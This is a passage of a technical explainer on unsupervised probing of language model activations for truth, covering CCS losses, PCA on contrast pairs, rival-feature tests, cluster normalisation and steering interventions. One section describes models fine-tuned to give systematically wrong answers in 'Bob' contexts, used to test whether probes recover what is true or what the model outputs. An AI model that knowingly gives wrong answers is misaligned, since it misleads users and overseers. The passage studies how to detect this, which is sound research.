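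If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving both texts 0.5 is consistent but doesn't favor either answer, so the consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.25. The table adds a few other cases. Its last column uses a corrected confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

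| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction comes from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). The original loss favours low probabilities for no good reason. For example, the first two rows are mirror images, but their original totals are 0.05 and 0.02.

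Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting vectors and keep the trained probe with the lowest loss. The corrected loss doesn't determine the sign of the direction. Replacing every p by 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, so θ and −θ are equally good. Burns and colleagues compute the test accuracy for both signs and report the higher one. With 400 test questions, this raises the chance level only from 50% to about 52%.

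They also suggest a way to choose the sign without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains these joint statements is therefore the false one, provided the model represents "and" correctly. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, use this logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, instead uses its training labels, but only to choose the sign of the CCS score.

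The probe's outputs lie between 0 and 1, but they are not well-calibrated probabilities. Fry and colleagues trained CCS probes on two parts of the UnifiedQA model, using BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The probe whose outputs were farther from 0.5 was right 52% of the time, and the one whose outputs clustered around 0.5 was right 98% of the time.

### The top principal component of the pair differences

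Burns and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. They also tried a much simpler method, which finds the top principal component of the normalised pair differences x̃⁺ − x̃⁻ and answers yes or no by the sign of each pair's score along it.

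Emmons (2023) calculated in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that this simpler method reaches 97% of CCS's accuracy, and that a second alternative, which looks for a direction along which the data form two clumps, reaches 98%. These ratios use accuracies of 69.2% and 69.8% for the two methods, but the results table of Burns and colleagues gives 70.1% and 70.2%, which would make both ratios about 98.5%. With either set of figures, most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs, and CCS's new loss adds little.

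Fry and colleagues found that the loss matters even less. Across five datasets and activations from three models, the principal component averaged 73.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.1%. Random directions averaged 63.9% when each was given the sign that scored higher. They therefore achieve much of CCS's margin over 50% on average, as long as the activations come from normalised contrast pairs.

The two methods are less different than they seem. Because the normalised activations average to zero on each side, the variance of the differences along a direction u of length 1 is

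E[(u·x̃⁺)²] + E[(u·x̃⁻)²] − 2E[(u·x̃⁺)(u·x̃⁻)]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, as the confidence loss requires. The last term is large when the two members of a pair have scores on opposite sides of zero, as the consistency loss requires. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose.

PCA's good results depend on which token the activations come from. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared the methods on nine datasets at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The first principal component matched CCS on most of them when the activations came from the answer word. When they came from the full stop after it, the component's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS was at least 91% accurate. The truth direction was the second component in two of those datasets and the fourth in the other.

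### How the losses trade variance against consistency

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with one loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS worked well. The confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. When they ruled out the trivial solutions in which every score is zero, the consistency loss still reached only 58% to 74%.

A direction along which activations hardly vary is consistent by default, since its scores are all close to zero and its probabilities close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes θ away from such directions and towards those with high variance. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, directions trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component. Favouring high variance helps the method find the concept when the concept is salient, but hinders it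 when something else is.

Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to variance instead. One version of their method minimises

E[(u·x̃⁺)(u·x̃⁻)]

over directions of length 1. That is the last term of the decomposition, without the two confidence terms. The minimum is an eigenvector, so the method needs no random starts. It matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was stable. An earlier method by Schouten and colleagues makes each activation the mirror image of its partner. The squared distance between x̃⁺ and the reflection of x̃⁻ is ‖x̃⁺ − x̃⁻‖² + 4(u·x̃⁺)(u·x̃⁻), so it rewards the same thing.

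Fry and colleagues put the two extremes on one scale. They minimise

λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

where σ_d² is the mean square of the scores of the pair differences, and σ_m² is the same for the pair sums. At λ = 0 this is PCA on the differences. At λ = ½ it is equivalent to the eigenvector method. They then searched for the λ whose direction came closest to CCS, and found values between 0.90 and 0.99 in every case, so CCS behaves as if it cares far more about making the members of a pair cancel than about separating them widely.

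To see the effect on the direction, suppose that concept A or B in the toy model stands for truth. The pairs are matched as before, so 15 of the 16 units of vertical variance come from a topic that both texts in a pair share.

| λ | A: cosine with difference of means | A: cosine with best probe | B: cosine with difference of means | B: cosine with best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PCA on differences) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
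| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

PCA on the pair differences again returns the difference of means, because both members of a pair share a topic, which cancels. The topic doubles in the pair sums, so a method that penalises those sums, as CCS does, finds a direction that responds less to the topic and is close to the best probe. CCS should therefore be compared with a logistic probe first. A low cosine between the CCS direction and the difference of means may have the same harmless cause as the low cosine between a probe and the difference of means.

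### What the loss leaves open

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that count against this argument.

The first result is that, for every yes/no feature of the questions, a probe that tracks the feature can reach the best possible loss. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question mentions an animal. A probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs always add to one, and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero. The resulting classifier answers each question according to h, regardless of the correct answer.

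The second theorem applies to any probe and any rule g for answering the questions. If we replace both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer disagrees with g, the new probe gives the same answer as g on every question and has the same corrected loss as the original. In the worked example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the corrected total is 0.02 for both pairs. The theorem needs the correction because the two pairs have different totals under the original loss.

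A low CCS loss is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth. But Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems don't show that training finds such probes, or that a linear probe can express them. For example, if a direction in the activations represents "mentions an animal", both texts in a pair have the same score along it. A linear probe on that direction gives the two texts equal probabilities, which is consistent only at 0.5. To follow the animal rule with a low loss, a linear probe needs a direction along which the score flips between "Yes" and "No", and flips in opposite ways for questions with and without animals. Truth flips between "Yes" and "No" by definition, and so does "agrees with the opinion stated in the prompt", which Farquhar and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

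Small samples weaken this protection. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, or 1,200 activations for a single prompt. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, those activations will generally be independent enough for a linear probe to fit almost any division of the training questions with nearly zero loss. However, CCS probes also worked on new questions, which a probe fit to an arbitrary division would not do. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset itself. This transfer rules out arbitrary fits, but the probes could still be tracking a different feature that flips in the same way in every dataset.

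When more than one direction has a low loss, the one that contrast-consistent search finds depends on where training starts and which directions it reaches first. Training tends to reach high-variance directions first.

### Cosines between CCS probes

Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes from different random starts for each dataset and set of activations, then measured cosines with them. They seem to have averaged the absolute values of the cosines, since random directions average 0.02 instead of 0. The table shows four of their 20 settings and the overall average. The RTE task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

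| Setting | CCS accuracy | PCA accuracy | Cosine, CCS with CCS | Cosine, CCS with PCA | Cosine, CCS with labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DeBERTa | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| BoolQ, UnifiedQA decoder | 97.8% | 87.3% | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| RTE, UnifiedQA encoder | 51.8% | 52.8% | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Amazon, GPT-Neo | 59.5% | 57.3% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 20 | 71.1% | 73.1% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

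On IMDB, CCS and PCA are both about 95% accurate, but their directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.06. That is less than two standard deviations from zero for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Random starts can't explain the difference between the methods, because CCS probes trained from different starts have a cosine of 0.94 with one another. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree on more answers than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. The directions probably differ mostly where activations hardly vary or where the contributions of the two members of a pair cancel. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the pair differences would therefore be a fairer comparison, but Fry and colleagues didn't compute one.

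The direction from their own loss was the closest match to the CCS direction, with an average cosine of 0.63. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose λ to maximise it.

CCS can find nearly the same direction from different starts even when that direction doesn't track truth, because the loss can clearly favour some other feature of the training data. On RTE, the CCS probes from different starts had a cosine of 0.97 with each other, but they were right about half the time. They were also nearly perpendicular to the probe trained on labels, which reached 70.5% accuracy.

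When CCS finds different directions from different random starts, the reason is usually that several directions do well on its loss. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. With activations from the answer word, accuracy barely changed between starts on five datasets, but it ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In their eigenvector method, each eigenvalue measures how consistent a direction is relative to its variance. The datasets where CCS was unstable had several eigenvalues of similar size rather than one that stood out.

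They looked more closely at COPA, where a model must choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. Two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue tracked whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. A researcher who trains CCS from many starts should therefore report the cosines among all the probes. Keeping only the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, hides the others.

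## Testing whether an unsupervised method found the intended concept

CCS can return nearly the same direction from every random start even when that direction doesn't track truth. Truth labels can expose this failure, but they don't identify the feature the method found instead. Researchers can test for a specific alternative by adding a second feature with known labels to the texts and checking whether the direction tracks that feature or truth.

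### Adding a rival feature

The test has four steps.

1. Pick a rival feature and assign it to the questions at random. If the texts already contain a suitable one, such as political leaning, check that it is unrelated to the labels for the concept.
2. Fit the method to the original and the modified texts from many random starts, and keep every probe.
3. Score each probe against both sets of labels. Do the same for random directions and for a probe trained on the concept's labels. If the labelled probe does well and the unsupervised one doesn't, the activations contain the concept but something else is more salient.
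4. Swap the roles, so that the prompt asks for the rival. A method that always follows the same feature will pass one version and fail the other.

The two features give the same answer on half of the questions and opposite answers on the other half. Each answer in the second half is right for exactly one feature, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 150%. A probe that scores 95% on truth can score at most 55% on the rival feature, and a probe that scores 75% on both is tracking a mixture of the two.

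A rival can enter the direction even if it is identical in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how. Suppose half of the prompts end in one extra word and half in another, and the model's response to "Yes" or "No" depends on that word. The word effect m from the simple model of CCS then has two values, m₁ and m₂. Normalisation subtracts only their average, so the difference within a pair becomes

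tᵢδ ± a, where a = m₁ − m₂

The sign of *a* depends on which extra word the prompt contains. If δ and *a* are perpendicular and there is little other variation, PCA returns whichever is longer.

In the toy model, suppose concept B is truth, so δ = (4, 1), and we match the pairs as before. The table shows the first principal component of the pair differences as the rival's effect along the vertical axis grows.

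| Rival's effect a | Cosine with truth direction | Cosine with rival direction | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.24 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 99.6% | 50.3% |
| (0, 4) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| (0, 6) | 0.41 | 0.98 | 50.1% | 99.9% |

The truth signal is the same in every row, and the difference of means still answers 98.5% of the questions correctly in the last row.

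### Five experiments with rival features

Farquhar and colleagues ran such tests on T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla 70B. Their main datasets were film reviews (IMDB), yes/no questions about passages (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). They fitted CCS, PCA and k-means to contrast pairs with 50 random seeds per method, and compared these methods with random probes and with logistic regression trained on the labels.

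**Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla and film reviews, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified sentiment well on the original prompts but fell to chance (50%) on the modified ones. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with high accuracy. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, while the rest formed a second, less accurate group.

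The result depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, the top principal component of Chinchilla's activations corresponded to the correct answer and the second to the random word, so PCA and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the random word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of a review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The researchers note that the probes may detect only whether the word for her view matches the word at the end of the prompt,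 rather than represent her opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia to test the effect of an implied opinion. The prompt never gave Alice's view of the question at hand, but its worked examples showed her choosing the wrong topic whenever the right one was "company", because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the questions were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those questions, although they did well on the others. PCA and k-means remained accurate. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the non-company questions, because a sign chosen on all the questions could have hidden the effect.

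Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result in Mistral-7B, where no CCS probe followed Alice. They suspect that her view is less salient in a smaller model. The model's own answers did follow her, and its accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed her bias. Here the unsupervised probes were more reliable than the model's output.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. One was plain, one asked for literal and careful answers, and one attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with either of the last two prompts than with the plain one. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

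Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with a dataset they considered less ambiguous. PCA was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the other two, while CCS was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 73% and 76% with the others. A probe trained on labels was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the instructions seem to have changed how salient truth was.

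**Agreement between methods.** Two methods that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. CCS and PCA agree more often than this kind of calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that methods with other motivations may fail in the same way. The agreement is weak evidence on its own, because any two methods will tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

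### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues propose removing the competing feature before fitting the probe. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster the averages with an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. They then fit CCS or PCA as usual.

In the simple model, the average of a pair is cᵢ, the part that both texts share. It contains the extra word's effect but not the truth signal, which cancels because it has opposite signs in the two texts. If the clusters match the extra words, the word's effect is constant within each cluster, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. In the toy model, this makes every row of the table match the first.

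The next table gives their accuracies for film reviews in Mistral-7B. They normalised the test questions in the ordinary way, which leaves the rival's effect in them and makes the test harder.

| Rival | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
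| Stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair closed 59% to 72% of the gap to the labelled probe in three of the four rows, but almost none of it in the fourth, PCA with the stated opinion. Across six models, the gains were smaller for the opinion than for the random words. In Phi-2, cluster normalisation made the probes worse on the opinion test.

Cluster normalisation can also remove the concept. For film reviews, the shared part cᵢ includes the review, so the clusters could separate positive reviews from negative ones. Every question in a cluster would then have the same right answer, and subtracting the cluster's mean would erase the truth signal. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the pair averages carry no information about truth.

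Cluster normalisation can't remove a rival feature that varies from question to question in the way truth does. For example, a probe might follow the beliefs of a character who accepts common myths. The character is right on most questions and wrong on a scattered few, and the pair averages may not show which ones it gets wrong. Cluster normalisation didn't make the results any less sensitive to prompt wording, and its authors say that it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in future methods, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict Internet text, and each set of beliefs satisfies the same consistency rules as knowledge.

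### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a test in which the wrong answers are known in advance, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

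"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" fitted probes to the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the model outputs the correct answer, so a probe could learn either what is correct or what the model will output. The two can differ in Bob's contexts, so testing there shows which one the probe learned.

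A probe trained on Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts had an AUROC of 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each probe closed. The last column is for unsupervised probes fitted to all the data, including Bob's contexts.

| Method, on contrast pairs | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 75% | – |
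| Difference of means | 72% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. The unsupervised probes rarely followed the model's wrong output, and those that did well on Alice's questions also did well on Bob's. Labelled probes were less predictable because some of them followed the model's output instead in later layers. These results are among the better evidence for unsupervised methods, although the labelled probes still scored higher on average.

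The drop in the last column is a serious problem for unsupervised methods, because the main reason to train a probe without labels is to let it learn from questions nobody can answer reliably. Here those questions made the probe worse. Mixing Alice's and Bob's contexts probably has the same effect as mixing "Banana" and "Shed", since it adds a feature that divides the pairs into groups.

Varied prompts caused a similar problem. When Mallen and colleagues used many differently worded prompts with Mistral-7B, the share for CCS fell from 67% to −1%, and the share for PCA fell from 59% to 6%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised the shares to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA. A fixed ending is an easy precaution that leaves fewer differences between prompts at the token where researchers read the activations.

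A probe trained on labels can also fail to generalise. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested such a probe alongside CCS and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

### Random probes and perpendicular probes

An unsupervised method has to beat random directions, which sometimes do surprisingly well. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) scored untrained probes with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, as in the evaluation of CCS, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five.

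A simple calculation shows what the 75% implies. Suppose the noise in the pair differences is the same in every direction, and let k be the typical distance of each class mean from the midpoint along a random direction, in standard deviations. The average accuracy of a random direction is then

½ + arctan(k)/π

This equals 75% when k = 1. Along the difference of means, the distance would be √d times as large, or 32 standard deviations when d = 1,024. Real noise isn't spread so evenly, but a great many directions separate classes that are anywhere near this far apart.

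Roger found many such directions by repeating CCS, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate. Removing the difference of means from the activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns disagreed, arguing that 20 probes that sort the statements the same way are equivalent for finding true ones. The experiment can't settle this unless someone compares the probes' answers on questions where the true answer differs from the one a rival feature would give. It does show that a cosine of zero between two probes doesn't rule out that they read the same feature.

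Roger also found evidence in favour of CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as probes trained on each dataset separately, so CCS isn't just fitting quirks of individual datasets.

### Unsupervised elicitation on newer models

More recent work often drops the probe and fine-tunes the model on labels that it generates itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that maximises

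Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

minus a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which favours labels that follow a single concept. Starting from eight random labels, the search adds or revises one label at a time. With Llama 3 models, fine-tuning on the result matched fine-tuning on correct labels for TruthfulQA and for checking solutions to school maths problems.

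In a test designed to fail, the same study by Wen and colleagues used pairs of poems in which the preferred one always mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing. This result shows that unsupervised elicitation can't recover an arbitrary preference, but the test doesn't cover cases where the prompt names the right concept and another concept is more salient.

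*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of methods of this kind. It argues that pretraining acts as supervision, because most coherent but false sets of labels contradict what the model has learned and therefore score poorly. This may rule out labels that follow a conspiracy theory, but it doesn't obviously rule out labels for political leaning or toxicity, which a pretrained model has also learned well and can label coherently.

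*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unsupervised methods find the intended concept in Llama 3.1 8B. It compares CCS, PCA, a probe trained on easy labelled statements, and a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. Earlier work had found that this prompting method produces labels about as accurate as those from Wen and colleagues' method, with much less compute.

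One test used pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect. A random solution in each pair was altered by adding a character who agreed with it, adding punctuation, or changing its tense. Accuracy fell most for the most salient change.

They also used datasets with two natural features. One contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the other contains news comments labeled for toxicity and other kinds of incivility. The prompt specified which feature to classify. Most methods did well when the prompt specified political leaning or toxicity and poorly when it specified the competing feature, so they were finding the more salient feature regardless of the prompt.

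Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled examples. Both helped sometimes, but neither was reliable.

The salience problem therefore persists in newer models and affects prompting as well as linear probes. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, and none of these studies ran the rival-feature test on a frontier model. Evidence on how the problem changes with scale and training is mixed. Rival features interfered less in T5-FLAN-XXL after instruction tuning. The implied opinion interfered with probes in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla but not in Mistral-7B.

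### Reading a cosine with a labelled direction

A high cosine between an unsupervised direction and a labelled one shows that the concept was among the most salient features of those pairs. The method may still miss the concept in other texts, where another feature may be stronger. If a competing feature correlates with the labels, both directions can also contain it, as with first-person writing in Klein's product reviews.

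A direction can have a fairly high cosine with the intended concept and still be a mixture of that concept and a rival. In the toy model, a direction with a cosine of 0.82 with truth also had a cosine of 0.75 with the rival, and it misclassified almost a fifth of the questions. It is therefore worth extracting a labelled direction for the rival as well. For CCS and PCA on contrast pairs, this should be the difference of means between the normalised pair differences of the two groups that the rival's labels define. The same calculation on raw activations would mostly capture what the two texts of a pair share.

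A low cosine is harder to interpret, because two perfect classifiers can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate axis separates the classes perfectly, but its cosine with the difference of means is 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. The covariance-weighted cosine would be 1. Accuracy and the cosines between directions found from different random starts help narrow down the explanation.

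| Accuracy on the labels | Cosine between random starts | Likely reason for a low cosine with the labelled direction |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both directions read the concept, with different weights |
| High | Low | Many directions separate the classes, and training stops at different ones |
| Near that of random directions | High | The method found another salient feature |
| Near that of random directions | Low | Several features fit about equally well, or none stands out |

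CCS on the RTE task, described earlier, belongs in the third row. To find out what the feature is, one can score the texts along that direction and read those with the highest and lowest scores. PCA has no random starts, so split-half agreement can replace the second column.

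## Comparing what the directions do to the model's output

When two directions classify the same texts equally well but have a low cosine similarity, scoring more texts of the same kind won't show which one the model uses. Researchers have to intervene on the model with each direction and compare the effects on its output. The comparison is fair only if they match the strength of the interventions, test them on new texts, include a random direction as a control, and measure the damage to the rest of the model's output.

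### How strong to make the intervention

A direction has no length of its own, so the researcher has to choose how far to move the activations. Published work uses at least three rules, and each could be described as equal scaling:

- *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* scales every vector to length 1 and multiplies it by the same number.
- Marks and Tegmark scale each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives the score of the average true one.
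- Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, move the activations by a multiple of their standard deviation along each direction.

Under Marks and Tegmark's rule, the vector added for a unit-length direction u is (u·δ)u, where δ is the difference of means. Its length is ‖δ‖ times the cosine between u and δ. The difference of means is therefore added at full length, while a probe direction whose cosine with it is 0.3 is added at 30% of that length.

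The table applies the three rules to concept A in the toy model. The last column assumes that the later layers respond only to movement along the difference of means.

| Rule | Step along difference of means | Step along best probe | Probe's effect, relative to difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| Same change in score as between the class means | 4.12 | 1.94 | 22% |
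| One standard deviation | 4.40 | 1.68 | 18% |

The directions are the same in every row, but the difference of means looks twice as effective as the probe under one rule and more than five times as effective under another. It is better to test each direction at a range of strengths and report the whole curve. A researcher who reports only the best strength should choose it using texts that are not in the final measurement.

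The test texts should also differ from the ones used to find the directions, preferably in subject as well as wording. The control should apply the same procedure to several random vectors of the same lengths. Vectors computed from shuffled labels are a stricter control, for the reasons given in the section on chance levels.

Removing a direction from the activations doesn't require choosing a strength. But if the output doesn't change, the model may still have been using the direction, because other components can compensate. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for such experiments, gives an example with three attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as copying the right name into the answer. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages barely changed the model's preference for the right name, which went from 3.48 to 3.52.

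### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

The best-known comparison is still Marks and Tegmark's, from 2023. They extracted truth directions from one kind of statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on another, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". They had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE, and they added each direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

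For each group of statements, let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The normalised indirect effect of adding the direction to false statements is

(PD_false, after − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

The effect is 0 if the intervention changes nothing, and 1 if it makes the model as confident that false statements are true as it is about true ones. Suppose PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. An intervention that raises PD for false statements to 0.37 has an effect of 0.77. The formula for making the model treat true statements as false is the same with the groups swapped.

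The table gives both effects, with false to true first.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic probe | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic probe | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
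| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic probe | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic probe | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means from city statements had about five times the effect of the logistic probe, although the two classified the test statements with similar accuracy. The scaling rule probably exaggerates this gap. If the effect is proportional to movement along the difference of means, the rule makes the ratio of the two effects equal to the square of the cosine between the directions. The measured ratios, 0.13/0.77 and 0.19/0.90, would then correspond to cosines of 0.41 and 0.46. If the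 two directions had been scaled to equal length, the probe would have had 40% to 50% of the effect of the difference of means, instead of about 20%.

The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared in the 70B model. When both used truth data, the difference of means was still ahead by 0.03 to 0.20 at making the model treat false statements as true. Most effects were close to 1 for making it treat true statements as false, so there was little room to measure a difference between the methods.

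Directions that classified better did not always have a larger effect on the model's output. In the 13B model, training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish words, but the effects of the difference-of-means direction fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53.

The last two rows show that a successful intervention does not prove that a direction represents truth. The "likely" data contain no factual claims, only texts that end in a probable or an improbable token. Directions from these data were poor at classifying truth in general, yet in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also more probable (the correlation is 0.95). Repeating the test on the negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89,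 would help separate truth from probability.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the intervention on the 13B model, using the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations. They measured effects of 0.88 and 0.98, against the original 0.85 and 0.97, which confirms that the result is reproducible on the same model and data. For the logistic probe, they compared classification accuracy rather than the effect of intervening, so the gap between the two methods' effects is less well supported than the difference-of-means result.

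### Damage to other text

A large enough push in any direction makes a model's text unreadable, so researchers have to weigh the size of the effect against the damage. Li and colleagues measured both in LLaMA-7B. They used directions in the outputs of a few dozen attention heads, not in the residual stream. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. This keeps a model from scoring well by always answering "I have no comment".

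They measured damage by how far the intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately.

| Direction | Best strength | Truthful × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
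| Logistic probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

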